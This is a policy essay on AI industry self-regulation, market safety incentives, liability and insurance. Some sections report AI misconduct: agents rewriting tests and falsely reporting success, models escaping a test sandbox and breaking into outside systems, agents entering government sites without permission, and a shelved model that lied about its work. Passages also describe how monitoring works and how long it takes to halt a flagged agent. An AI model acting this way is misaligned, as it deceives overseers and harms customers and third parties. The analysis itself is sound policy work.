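In 2002 the association announced that members would need outside certification of their management systems, and the requirement took effect in 2005. Certification seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) follows 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and finds no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) finds no significant effect on accidents over the same years. One likely reason is that an auditor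 can certify a company's system for managing pollution without requiring the company to pollute less.

Responsible Care helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King find that after it began, an average accident had almost no effect on other companies' share prices. The improvement was in how investors reacted to accidents at member companies, perhaps because these companies had opened their plants to visitors and explained the risks in advance. Other things also changed over those years, but fading memories of Bhopal did not explain the result. If Barnett and King are right, the programme weakened the companies' main reason for policing one another, because one company's accident now barely hurt the others' share prices.

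### Penalties, numbers and the regulator in the background

| | Meat inspection since 1906 | INPO since 1979 | Responsible Care since 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Government inspectors inside the plant | Visiting teams that include other operators' staff | Each company itself, then outside certifiers from 2005 |
| Who can punish | The government | The NRC, the insurer and other chief executives | The trade association, which rarely if ever did |
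| Who takes part | Hundreds of plants at first | A few dozen companies at first | 130 companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996 |
| Effect on safety | Less visibly diseased meat, but little protection from bacteria | A large improvement of uncertain cause | No cut in pollution, probably fewer accidents |

All three have lasted for decades, so their age is a poor guide to how well they work.

INPO and Responsible Care each began after an accident that frightened its industry, but a company that ignored INPO risked losing the right to run its plant. King and Lenox think INPO also benefited from having few members and little competition between them. Antitrust law limits the penalties a trade association can impose.

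Competition may harm self-policing less than it seems to. From the late 1990s, many American reactors passed from regulated monopolies to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) found no sign that safety got worse at those plants. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still supervised them, so the finding shows only that self-policing can survive competition when a strong regulator remains.

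In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King lists three features of programmes that work: pressure from outside the industry, impartial checks, and a way to revise the rules. Responsible Care added outside checks in 2005 but still had no regulator ready to act on the results, which may be another reason certification changed so little. But three cases can't show which feature matters most, especially since INPO had all three features and a profit motive.

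AI developers resemble nuclear operators in some ways. There are few of them, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) predicts that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage all their reputations. But they compete as hard as chemical companies do, and no American regulator can revoke their right to operate, as the NRC can for a nuclear plant.

### Copying finance's self-regulatory bodies

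*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes using a system from finance to regulate AI companies. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that regulates American stockbrokers, and every brokerage has to join. It writes rules, inspects its more than 3,000 members, and can fine them or ban them from the business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA. The SEC must approve major rules, can reverse minor ones within 60 days, and hears appeals.

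Thomas proposes that Congress create a new agency and require every AI developer above a certain size to join a body like FINRA. Thomas suggests that this body could be the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary association that in April 2026 included every major frontier developer except xAI. Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors. If a new model scored above a set level on a test for biological risks, its developer would have to submit further test results before releasing it. The body could suspend a model released without those results and fine the developer, and the agency could sue if the body did nothing.

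The statute would supply much of what Responsible Care lacked. Every large developer would have to take part, and someone could punish those that broke the rules. It would also ease developers' worries about competition law.

The similarity to INPO is weaker. Most nuclear operators sold electricity in separate territories, so they could show each other their mistakes with little risk to their business. An engineer on loan from a rival AI developer could learn valuable secrets by inspecting an unreleased model. A board of about a dozen competitors might also go easy on one another, or find fault with whoever was ahead. Thomas recognises the danger of giving so few members so much power and relies on the independent directors, whistleblower protections and a government agency willing to intervene to limit it.

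But the agency may not know when to intervene. Thomas wants insiders to write the rules because governments lack their knowledge and can't pay enough to hire them. The agency that approves those rules would have the same problem. To recognise a test that was too easy, it would need experts of its own with access to the models. Blandford and May similarly consider a competent, independent regulator necessary but not sufficient for safety in nuclear power.

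Self-regulation has also failed in finance. In 1994 economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more for many stocks, at investors' expense. The dealers' own association was responsible for policing them, and the SEC later made it give the public more seats on its board. Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, ran an enormous fraud for years, and neither FINRA nor the SEC stopped it. Thomas argues that a dozen AI developers would be easier to watch than thousands of brokers. That is probably true, but investors can recover some of their money after a fraud, and there may be no comparable remedy for an AI disaster.

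Thomas also plays down the risk that established developers would write rules to keep newcomers out, because training a frontier model already costs billions and compliance would add little to that. But Stigler's theory suggests that even if the rules were cheap to follow, established developers could favour tests that suited their own models, and a newcomer would have to pass those tests before it could sell anything.

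The system might also be slower than Thomas hopes. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision, reasoning that the Constitution probably does not let a private body expel a broker on its own. A developer whose model the AI body had suspended could make a similar argument. The agency could answer it by reviewing suspensions within hours, but only if it had enough expert staff.

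Thomas believes Congress could pass the plan because developers would get one set of national rules instead of many state ones, and safety campaigners would get rules with real penalties. This resembles the coalitions Yandle described. In a similar bargain in 1906, reformers got compulsory inspection, while the packers got their way on the fee and the dates. The important details in an AI law would be who chooses the tests and whether the agency can run its own.

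## Safety measures that protect a developer's property and sales

Developers adopt some safety measures even when no agency makes them, because the measures please customers or keep valuable technology out of other people's hands. Five have an especially strong commercial case:

| Measure | What the developer gains | What it has less reason to pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Making models follow instructions and not cheat | Customers who trust the product | Preventing rare failures that few customers ever see |
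| Checking who uses the riskiest capabilities | Sales to legitimate users, with less risk of scandal | Strict checks that turn away paying customers |
| Stopping rivals from training on a model's outputs | A longer lead over competitors | Catching a criminal who needs only a few answers |
| Containing models during tests | Protection for its own computers | Precautions that slow its research and mainly protect outsiders |
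| Securing model weights | Exclusive use of its main asset | Protection from thieves who would not compete with it |

### Models that do what customers ask

When a business asks an AI agent to fix a program, the agent might instead rewrite the tests so that the faulty program passes them, and then report success. Models can learn to cheat like this through reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in training without doing the job. A customer who discovers the cheating may switch to another developer, so developers have a financial reason to make their models honest and obedient. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes efforts to make models more honest about their actions and less likely to exploit weaknesses in how training scores them.

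Customers put the most pressure on developers over failures that customers see often. Suppose an agent does something disastrous once in every 10 million tasks. A business that gives it 10,000 tasks a year has about a 0.1% chance of a disaster each year, so it will hardly consider the risk when choosing a supplier. If a developer's agents carry out a billion tasks a year, they would cause about 100 disasters in that time. The developer could find and fix the problem, but few customers would have asked for a fix.

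A model's obedience also protects the person giving the instructions more than anyone else. Criminals want obedient models too, and even an honest customer might be pleased with an agent that bypassed another company's access rules to finish a job on time.

### Tsoy's model of who pays for safety

Most of the accidents that worry businesses are much smaller. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of a travel agency that uses a chatbot to serve customers. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, even though another company made the underlying model. Tsoy asks how much each company would spend to prevent such accidents if it cared only about profit.

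The model has one AI provider and several competing businesses, which act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its AI.
2. Each business bargains with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each business decides how much extra safety training to do itself.
4. The businesses compete for consumers.

A business's cost for each unit it produces is

*a* + *b*/*s*ᵝ

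Here *s* is the total amount of safety training, *a* is the cost that would remain if the training were perfect, *b* reflects how expensive accidents are, and *β* reflects how quickly training makes them rarer. If *β* is 1, a business that does some of its own training will want *s* to be proportional to the square root of *b*, so it will want twice as much training when accidents become four times as expensive.

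The provider can train the AI once for every business, but it collects only part of the benefit. Suppose ten businesses each want 10 units of safety training, and a unit costs $1 million whoever pays for it. General training is less useful to a business than training on its own data, so suppose that *n* units from the provider replace √*n* units that each business would otherwise buy. The eleven companies together do best if the provider supplies 25 units, which costs it $25 million and saves each business $5 million, or $50 million in all.

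But suppose the provider can recover only half of those savings through higher fees. It then gets back $25 million and only breaks even on its safety work. Its profit is highest when it supplies 6.25 units, which cost $6.25 million and bring in $12.5 million.

In this example, the provider's low spending wastes $6.25 million but doesn't make anyone less safe, because each business buys 7.5 units itself instead of 5. If the businesses do no safety training of their own, low spending by the provider makes the product less safe.

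The provider spends less on safety if the businesses pay by use, as many customers of frontier developers do, than if they pay a flat fee on top of the running costs. The businesses compete for customers by cutting their accident costs, so they generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. But competition also reduces their profits, which can lower total spending on safety.

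In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for safety training never reduces total safety, though a very strict minimum could drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which no real regulator achieves.

The model excludes catastrophic risk. It covers smaller errors that become predictably rarer as companies add training data, and it counts an accident only if it costs the businesses money. If a terrorist used a travel agency's chatbot to plan an attack, and the agency lost no customers and paid no penalty, the attack would add nothing to *b*. The agencies would not pay to prevent such an attack, so the provider could not pass the cost of prevention on to them.

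In the main version of the model, the provider also never suffers damage to its reputation. Real developers do, so Tsoy probably understates their reasons to prevent accidents that make the news. The model's pessimistic conclusion seems about right for harm to strangers that goes unreported.

### Checking who uses risky capabilities

Some capabilities are valuable to both honest and dishonest customers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company's Astra model, given the right tools, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Both a bank testing its own defences and a thief trying to rob it would pay for that ability.

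A developer that checks who its users are can sell its model to legitimate customers such as banks and refuse criminals. Without checks, it would have to weaken the model for everyone or risk blame for a wave of computer break-ins. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched a two-tier access programme for security work in August 2026, alongside a model called GPT-5.6 Cyber.

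A developer has a financial reason to add safety checks only until further checks cost it more than they save it. Suppose a stricter check would cost $2 million a year and drive away honest customers who bring in another $3 million of profit. It would also prevent one attack a year that does $50 million of damage, including $1 million in lost business for the developer. The check would be worthwhile for society but would leave the developer $4 million a year worse off. Making the developer liable for more of the damage could give it a financial reason to adopt the check.

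Checks also don't prevent misuse by an approved customer or by someone who steals their account. A developer can monitor what approved customers do, but companies testing their own defences may not want a supplier to read the results.

### Stopping rivals from copying a model

A company can copy much of a model's ability without stealing the model itself, by sending it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and it can be far cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. OpenAI announced on its *Security* news page on 30 September 2026 that it had disrupted a coordinated campaign of this kind.

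Whatever its rivals do, a developer gains from blocking distillation, because each successful copy creates a cheaper competitor. It can limit how many questions an account may ask, look for groups of accounts that behave alike, and ban companies that break its terms. The public may benefit too, since a copy can have many of the original's abilities without its safeguards.

But the developer is looking for something different from what the public fears most. A system that looks for unusual volumes of questions would catch a rival who might need millions of answers to copy a model, but it would miss someone planning to poison a water supply, who might need ten. Some defences against copying could also make safety harder to check. If a developer hides a model's step-by-step reasoning so that rivals can't train on it, outside researchers can't examine it either.

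### Containing models during tests

Developers test models for dangerous abilities inside isolated computer systems, often called sandboxes. They sometimes turn off a model's safeguards for these tests, because they learn little about how well a model could carry out an attack if it refuses to try. If the sandbox fails, the model can therefore escape with its safeguards off.

During the July 2026 escape that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. A developer's computers hold its code, data and unreleased models, so even a developer that cares nothing about outsiders has good reason to keep hostile programs out.

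This interest had not led OpenAI to take enough precautions before the incident. It monitored the training and internal uses it considered riskiest, but not every test in which a model used tools. Afterwards it paused a large part of its research, isolated its systems more strictly and expanded its monitoring. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research", including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models it meant to release.

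Monitoring alone uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. If running the models in a set of tests costs $100 million, monitoring them adds about $20 million. The developer pays that whether or not anything goes wrong, and would be tempted to cut monitoring to save money in a year without incidents.

The new system first looks for signs of trouble in the model's internal activity, then passes suspicious cases to AI investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to stop the activity. An agent could therefore keep running for up to an hour after the system first detects signs of trouble. That delay may be tolerable for OpenAI, which can rebuild its own servers, but it is worse for another company whose data the agent has copied in the meantime.

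By November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses that involved tools. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the incident showed isolation alone could not contain highly capable models.

Commercial interest probably explains part of this response, but OpenAI also faced political pressure. According to TechSpot, Bernie Sanders had threatened AI companies with action in the Senate if they did not slow down, and OpenAI announced its August slowdown little more than a week later. OpenAI might have done much the same without the threat, but it is hard to attribute the response to the market alone.

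### Securing model weights

Commercial interest ought to motivate developers to secure their model weights more easily than it motivates other safety measures, because a theft would hurt the developer whether or not its customers noticed the danger or its rivals took the same care.

A developer that protects its weights only for its own benefit will spend too little on security. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and other people $9 billion, perhaps because the thief would use the model for cyberattacks. Extra guards costing $40 million a year would lower the yearly chance of a theft by one percentage point. The developer would not hire them, because they would save it only $10 million a year on average, even though the average saving for everyone, including the developer, would be $100 million a year.

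The gap between the developer's loss and the harm to the public depends on who steals the model. A competitor that sold the stolen model would take customers from the developer. A foreign intelligence service that used it secretly might barely reduce the developer's sales, yet do far more damage to the public.

Once a better model is on sale, an older model's weights lose most of their commercial value, but they may still be good enough to help someone write malicious software. Old models become less dangerous as defenders improve, though not necessarily as fast as they lose value.

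### What 16 companies disclosed

In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, including some on testing, security and public reporting. The companies promised to protect unreleased model weights, guard against insider threats and limit access to staff who needed it. By July 2024, 16 companies had signed.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what each company had published about its conduct by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that it had taken the action described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers and agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

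The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed about a year after the first companies, came last with 13%.

The average score for model weight security was 17%, or 8 of 48 possible points. Eleven companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two of three points each. Only Anthropic's documents indicated a programme for detecting insider threats.

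The 17% score for weight security is surprisingly low if companies have such a strong interest in guarding their weights. It is low partly because many of the signatories had little to guard. Meta and Stability AI gave away the weights of their best-known models, and some of the others mostly built products on other companies' models. The study recommends that governments match commitments to a company's role. The 17% is therefore a weaker measure of frontier developers' security than it seems, although even the three companies with the highest scores on weight security missed a point.

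Secrecy explains more of the low scores. The companies had promised to protect their weights but had not promised to publish how, and a detailed description could help a thief. A company with excellent security would have scored zero if it had said nothing about it.

But secrecy can't explain all of the low scores in the study. Companies averaged just 34% on the commitment to let outsiders report security flaws, for example by offering rewards. A reward works only if people know about it, so a company has no reason to keep it secret. As Wang and colleagues point out, at least one company met each of the three weight-security criteria publicly, so others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

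In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework that explains how its safety and security practices align with legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The timing suggests that the law prompted the disclosure, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's security improved. A developer can also change its promises, as Anthropic has done with its security commitments.

Another explanation is that strict security slows research, because staff can't freely move data, share systems or connect to the internet. The events of 2026 make this more convincing. OpenAI had one of the best scores for weight security, yet after the Hugging Face incident it found shared services that might be vulnerable and access rights that it needed to cut back. It was trying to contain its own models, but many of the same weaknesses would help a thief. Its models had also become much more capable since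 2024, so what it found may partly reflect a new threat rather than neglect.

Harm to outsiders could explain why a developer with good security doesn't pay for excellent security, but not why a developer would have none, since a theft would hurt the developer too. Secrecy and the poor fit with some signatories probably account for most of the low average, while cost and harm to outsiders better explain weaknesses at the leading companies. Only inspections of the companies' actual security could show whether these explanations are right.

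Other results from the study fit a commercial explanation better. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps sell them. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first companies' business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, the commitments had less effect than one might infer from the high scores.

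### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But according to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (*Wall Street Journal*), it was also more deceptive, and did not always tell users the truth about what it had done. It was more likely to continue with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

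Zeff calls OpenAI's decision to shelve a new model a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety. The model failed tests of alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour matched what people wanted. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Safety is a plausible motive. OpenAI had a more capable model almost ready to sell, and held it back because its own researchers raised concerns. It could have released the model with a warning or blamed a delay on technical problems, but it made the unflattering admission that its model had been deceptive.

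OpenAI also had a strong commercial reason to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, because customers don't want to pay for an agent that lies about its work. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September. The cancellation therefore didn't leave customers without a product. OpenAI gave up whatever extra sales the newer model would have brought, but avoided the lost trust and possible lawsuits that a badly behaved agent could have caused. The extra sales might have been small, but nobody outside the company knows.

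The announcement also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Donald Trump, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). OpenAI had paused training in September, a week before the announcement, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission. Releasing another model with the same tendency would have looked reckless.

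A developer's concern for safety is easier to distinguish from its interest in profit when the two lead to different decisions. Both are reasons to hold back a model that lies to its users, but only safety is a reason to hold back one that serves its users perfectly and sometimes harms strangers without anyone noticing. Customers would have hated GPT-6.1 Astra's deception. Its tendency to act without permission is better evidence of OpenAI's motives, because NPR reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks. Customers pay for persistence, so some might well have preferred the model that OpenAI refused to sell.

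That is only modest evidence that OpenAI gave some weight to safety beyond what sales required, because harm to strangers had also become bad for business after the Hugging Face break-in. Better evidence would include how much OpenAI expected to lose in sales and whether it set the pass mark before it saw the results.

We also don't know what OpenAI would have done if a rival had just released a better model. In its April 2025 safety framework, the company wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI would not need this clause for safeguards that only make a product better, since customers dislike a deceptive agent whatever competitors are selling. The clause makes sense only if the company expects some of its safeguards to reduce its sales.

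## Liability and insurance as reasons to take care

A safeguard that reduces sales can still be worth adopting if skipping it would cost the developer more in court. The stricter check on users in the earlier example would leave the developer $4 million a year worse off but spare outsiders $49 million of damage. If the developer expected to compensate outsiders for more than about 8% of their losses, it would gain by adopting the check.

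The Trump administration is counting on this effect. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new safety rules. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak.

### Proving a case against an AI developer

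American courts usually judge accidents by the law of negligence. A victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. In theory, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. If a $1 million filter would remove a 1% chance of $200 million in damage, it would prevent $2 million in damage on average, so the developer should install it. In practice, as Trout points out, courts tend to compare a company with its competitors, so "reasonable care" may not include a cheap precaution that no developer takes.

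Some activities carry strict liability, which means the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. The victim still has to prove causation, which is hard when a criminal misuses an AI model. The developer can argue that the criminal chose to commit the crime and could have found the same information elsewhere. When an AI agent does the damage, its behaviour depends on the customer's instructions as well as the developer's training, and Eastland found few precedents for dividing liability between them.

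Even a strong lawsuit takes years. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) complain that most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, not in the expert investigations needed to find out what went wrong. A settlement costs the developer money, but if its terms are secret, other developers learn little from it.

The effects of these obstacles multiply. Suppose half of the victims sue, 30% of those who sue recover their full losses, and the developer pays them five years later. If the developer discounts the future at 10% a year, a dollar paid in five years costs it 62 cents today. In today's money, the developer therefore expects to pay about 9% of the victims' losses (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.62), barely enough to make the stricter check worthwhile. If only 15% of those who sued could prove their case, the figure would fall below 5% and the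 developer would skip the check.

### What the chatbot lawsuits changed

The clearest test of liability so far concerns chatbots and suicide. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle this case and several others on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

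The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his death that April. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. It told the court that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

Seven families filed further suits in November 2025. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) describes these as some of the earliest tests of developers' liability. In June 2026 a mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. In October the legal group Tech Justice Law announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. None of the cases against OpenAI appears to have reached a verdict.

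Both companies changed their products in the meantime:

| Date | New safeguard | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI shows a suicide helpline to users who mention self-harm, and filters more content for minors | Garcia sued on the day of the announcement |
| September 2025 | OpenAI lets parents link to a teenager's account, set limits and receive alerts about acute distress | The Raines had sued a month earlier, and a federal agency had opened an inquiry into chatbots and children |
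| November 2025 | Character.AI stops open-ended chat for users under 18 | Two senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors the day before the company announced this |
| January 2026 | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages, so that it can apply its teenage settings to likely minors | California's law on companion chatbots had just taken effect |

The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered, but they were not the only pressure on Character.AI. The company could hardly have built its first safeguards on the day Garcia sued, so it must have started earlier, perhaps because of the death or because it expected a suit. By late 2025, legislators and regulators were also demanding changes.

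Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors is the strongest evidence that outside pressure changed a company's behaviour, because the company gave up customers. It said, however, that minors were fewer than a tenth of its users. It is harder to say how many people the safeguards have protected. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer inadequate replies in conversations about mental health crises, but OpenAI measured this itself. The later lawsuits don't prove that the safeguards failed, since people often sue long after the harm.

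These families also had advantages that victims of a larger disaster might lack. They knew who had been hurt and which product was involved, and several had found the conversations on a phone or computer. People who caught an engineered disease would probably never see the attacker's chat history, and might not know that the attacker had used AI.

### When the damage is larger than the company

A company is judgment-proof if it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a developer worth $800 billion runs a 1% risk each year of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion a year. But the developer can lose at most the $800 billion it is worth, so it counts only 1% of $800 billion, or $8 billion a year, as its own expected loss. Victims and taxpayers bear the other $42 billion.

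In general, a developer with assets *A* that has a probability *p* of causing damage *D* counts a loss of

*p* × min(*A*, *D*)

This affects some precautions more than others. A precaution that cost $10 billion a year and halved the risk would prevent $25 billion of expected damage a year but save the developer only $4 billion, so the developer would not adopt it. Another precaution might leave the risk at 1% but limit the damage to $1 trillion, perhaps by making it easier to shut down a runaway system. That would prevent $40 billion of expected damage a year but save the developer nothing, because $1 trillion in damages would still bankrupt it.

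The risk of bankruptcy also has a small effect in the other direction. It makes safety slightly cheaper for a developer, because money already spent on safety can't be lost in a bankruptcy. With a 1% chance of disaster, the discount is only about 1%.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) gives the risk that developers could not pay for the harm they cause as a central reason to make them buy insurance. Trout's 2025 paper gives this reason much less weight. In it, Trout considers whether developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that any company can insure. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. OpenAI and Anthropic might have struggled to in mid-2025, but a developer worth $800 billion would not. Trout also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

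That conclusion depends on the size of the disaster. At $5 trillion, every developer is judgment-proof, and $20 billion of insurance would only raise the annual loss that the $800 billion developer takes into account from $8 billion to $8.2 billion. The developer would pay the extra $0.2 billion as a premium. All American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, so they could not cover such a disaster.

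Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes another proposal, which would make the other developers pay when one cannot. If five developers were each worth $800 billion and their liability had no cap, a $5 trillion disaster at one would ruin all five. Together they would then take into account $40 billion of the $50 billion in expected yearly damage, and each would have a strong reason to watch the others. But governments are unlikely to let one company's accident destroy an entire industry, and developers that expected a rescue would take much less of the damage into account.

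### How insurance could reduce harm

Insurers spread losses, but people disagree about whether they also prevent them. Insurance creates moral hazard, since a company has less reason to be careful once someone else will pay. Trout's framework, published in December 2025, sets out when insurance could reduce harm anyway:

1. Start with how careful the company would be without insurance.
2. Look for distortions, meaning reasons why it takes too little care, that an insurer would not share.
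3. Estimate how much less careful the company would become once it had insurance.
4. Estimate how much the insurer would do to prevent losses, through inspections, discounts, conditions of cover and safety research.
5. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

For example, suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost it $2 billion, an expected loss of $20 million. A safeguard costing $6 million a year would halve the chance. The developer's decision depends on how well it understands the risk and how the insurer sets the premium:

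| Situation | What the developer thinks the safeguard would save | Does it buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance, and it judges the risk correctly | $10 million | Yes |
| No insurance, and it thinks the risk is only 0.2% | $2 million | No |
| Full insurance at the same premium with or without the safeguard | Nothing | No |
| Full insurance, with a premium of $20 million that falls to $10 million with the safeguard | $10 million | Yes |

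Insurance gives a developer more reason to adopt a safeguard when the developer underestimates the risk and the insurer estimates it more accurately. It adds no reason if the developer already judges the risk correctly, and it weakens the developer's reason if the insurer can't tell who has the safeguard.

Trout finds several distortions among frontier developers. They are racing for market share, and their investors expect fast growth. Safety research is expensive, and competitors can copy much of it. A disaster at one company would damage every company's reputation. The industry is young and its founders are confident. The company most willing to race ahead may be the one that most underestimates the danger.

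These problems are worst for large, rare accidents that hurt outsiders. Customers already punish a developer for frequent failures in its products, so an insurer would add little there. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Insurance seems to have reduced disasters such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but it had little benefit for small, frequent emissions and sometimes made things worse.

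Whether insurers would make the effort depends on the market. According to Trout, they work hardest when they have a few large clients, and insiders say policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. Specialised insurers tend to do better than general ones. Clear, strict liability also helps. An insurer can reduce its payouts by preventing accidents or by hiring lawyers to win cases, and strict liability makes the lawyers less useful.

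### The lessons of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest existing market to AI insurance, and its record is mixed. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff (2025) argue that cyber insurers have struggled to tell careful clients from careless ones and have set premiums largely by the client's size and industry. This matches the third row of the table above, where the client gains nothing by being careful. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to have the same trouble because AI changes at least as fast as cyberattacks do.

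Some cyber insurers have made it harder for clients to learn from break-ins. After a break-in, the insurer may supply lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, because the report could become evidence of negligence. This protects the client in court but makes the next break-in harder to prevent.

Abraham and Schwarcz (2022) argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* that an insurer that pays to make its clients safer may lose them to a rival, which can offer a lower premium because the clients are now safer. Insurers that expect this will invest less in safety.

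Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, accepts much of this but thinks the market can improve. Cyber insurers used to rely on yearly questionnaires, but now scan their clients' systems continuously. They also refuse to cover companies without basic protections such as multi-factor authentication, which makes users prove their identity in more than one way. Laws that require companies to disclose break-ins have made break-ins harder to hide. AI insurers could similarly attack a model to find its weaknesses, which is far cheaper and safer than stress-testing a nuclear plant.

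Trout also argues that crude pricing has some value, because premiums that rise with a developer's size would at least discourage reckless expansion. This reply is weaker than the one about monitoring. A premium based on sales would do little about accidents during internal tests, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in, because tests bring in no sales.

Trout's evidence on profits has a similar limitation. In 2017, the year of the huge WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims. They charged enough in total to cover their claims, but that doesn't show that their clients became safer, and the insurers had protected themselves with many exclusions.

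Trout replies to Abraham and Schwarcz that insurers would not have the problem of losing clients if a single insurer covered the whole industry and the law required every developer to have cover. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can be effective. But a monopoly creates a new danger under the law of negligence. Courts compare companies with their competitors, so an insurer that covers all of them can keep its payouts low by keeping the industry's standards low. Trout's solution is strict liability, so the plan needs a second change in the law to fix a problem that the first would create.

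### What insurers cover and exclude in 2026

Developers and their customers already have several kinds of insurance that might pay for AI accidents:

| Type of policy | What it might pay for | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Technology errors and omissions | A customer's losses from a faulty AI agent, such as a bug in its code | Few policies mention AI, so the insurer may dispute the claim |
| General liability | Injury or property damage from a physical product that uses AI | Insurers can now add exclusions for generative AI |
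| Cyber | In unusual cases, a break-in that the AI made possible or made worse | Many policies exclude the largest attacks or pay little for them |

When a policy doesn't mention AI, courts tend to interpret any ambiguity in the policyholder's favour. Brokers told Trout in 2025 that existing policies would cover most of the AI accidents seen so far. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and many would like to end it because they never charged for the risk.

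Verisk, which writes standard wording for much of the American insurance industry, released exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation if they arise from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already written an exclusion for almost any claim involving AI, for policies that protect directors and professional firms. Allen (2026) warns in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that this retreat will make businesses slower to use AI.

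Insurance has never covered disasters well. Trout is almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure such as the power grid. The policies also cap the payout for any single claim.

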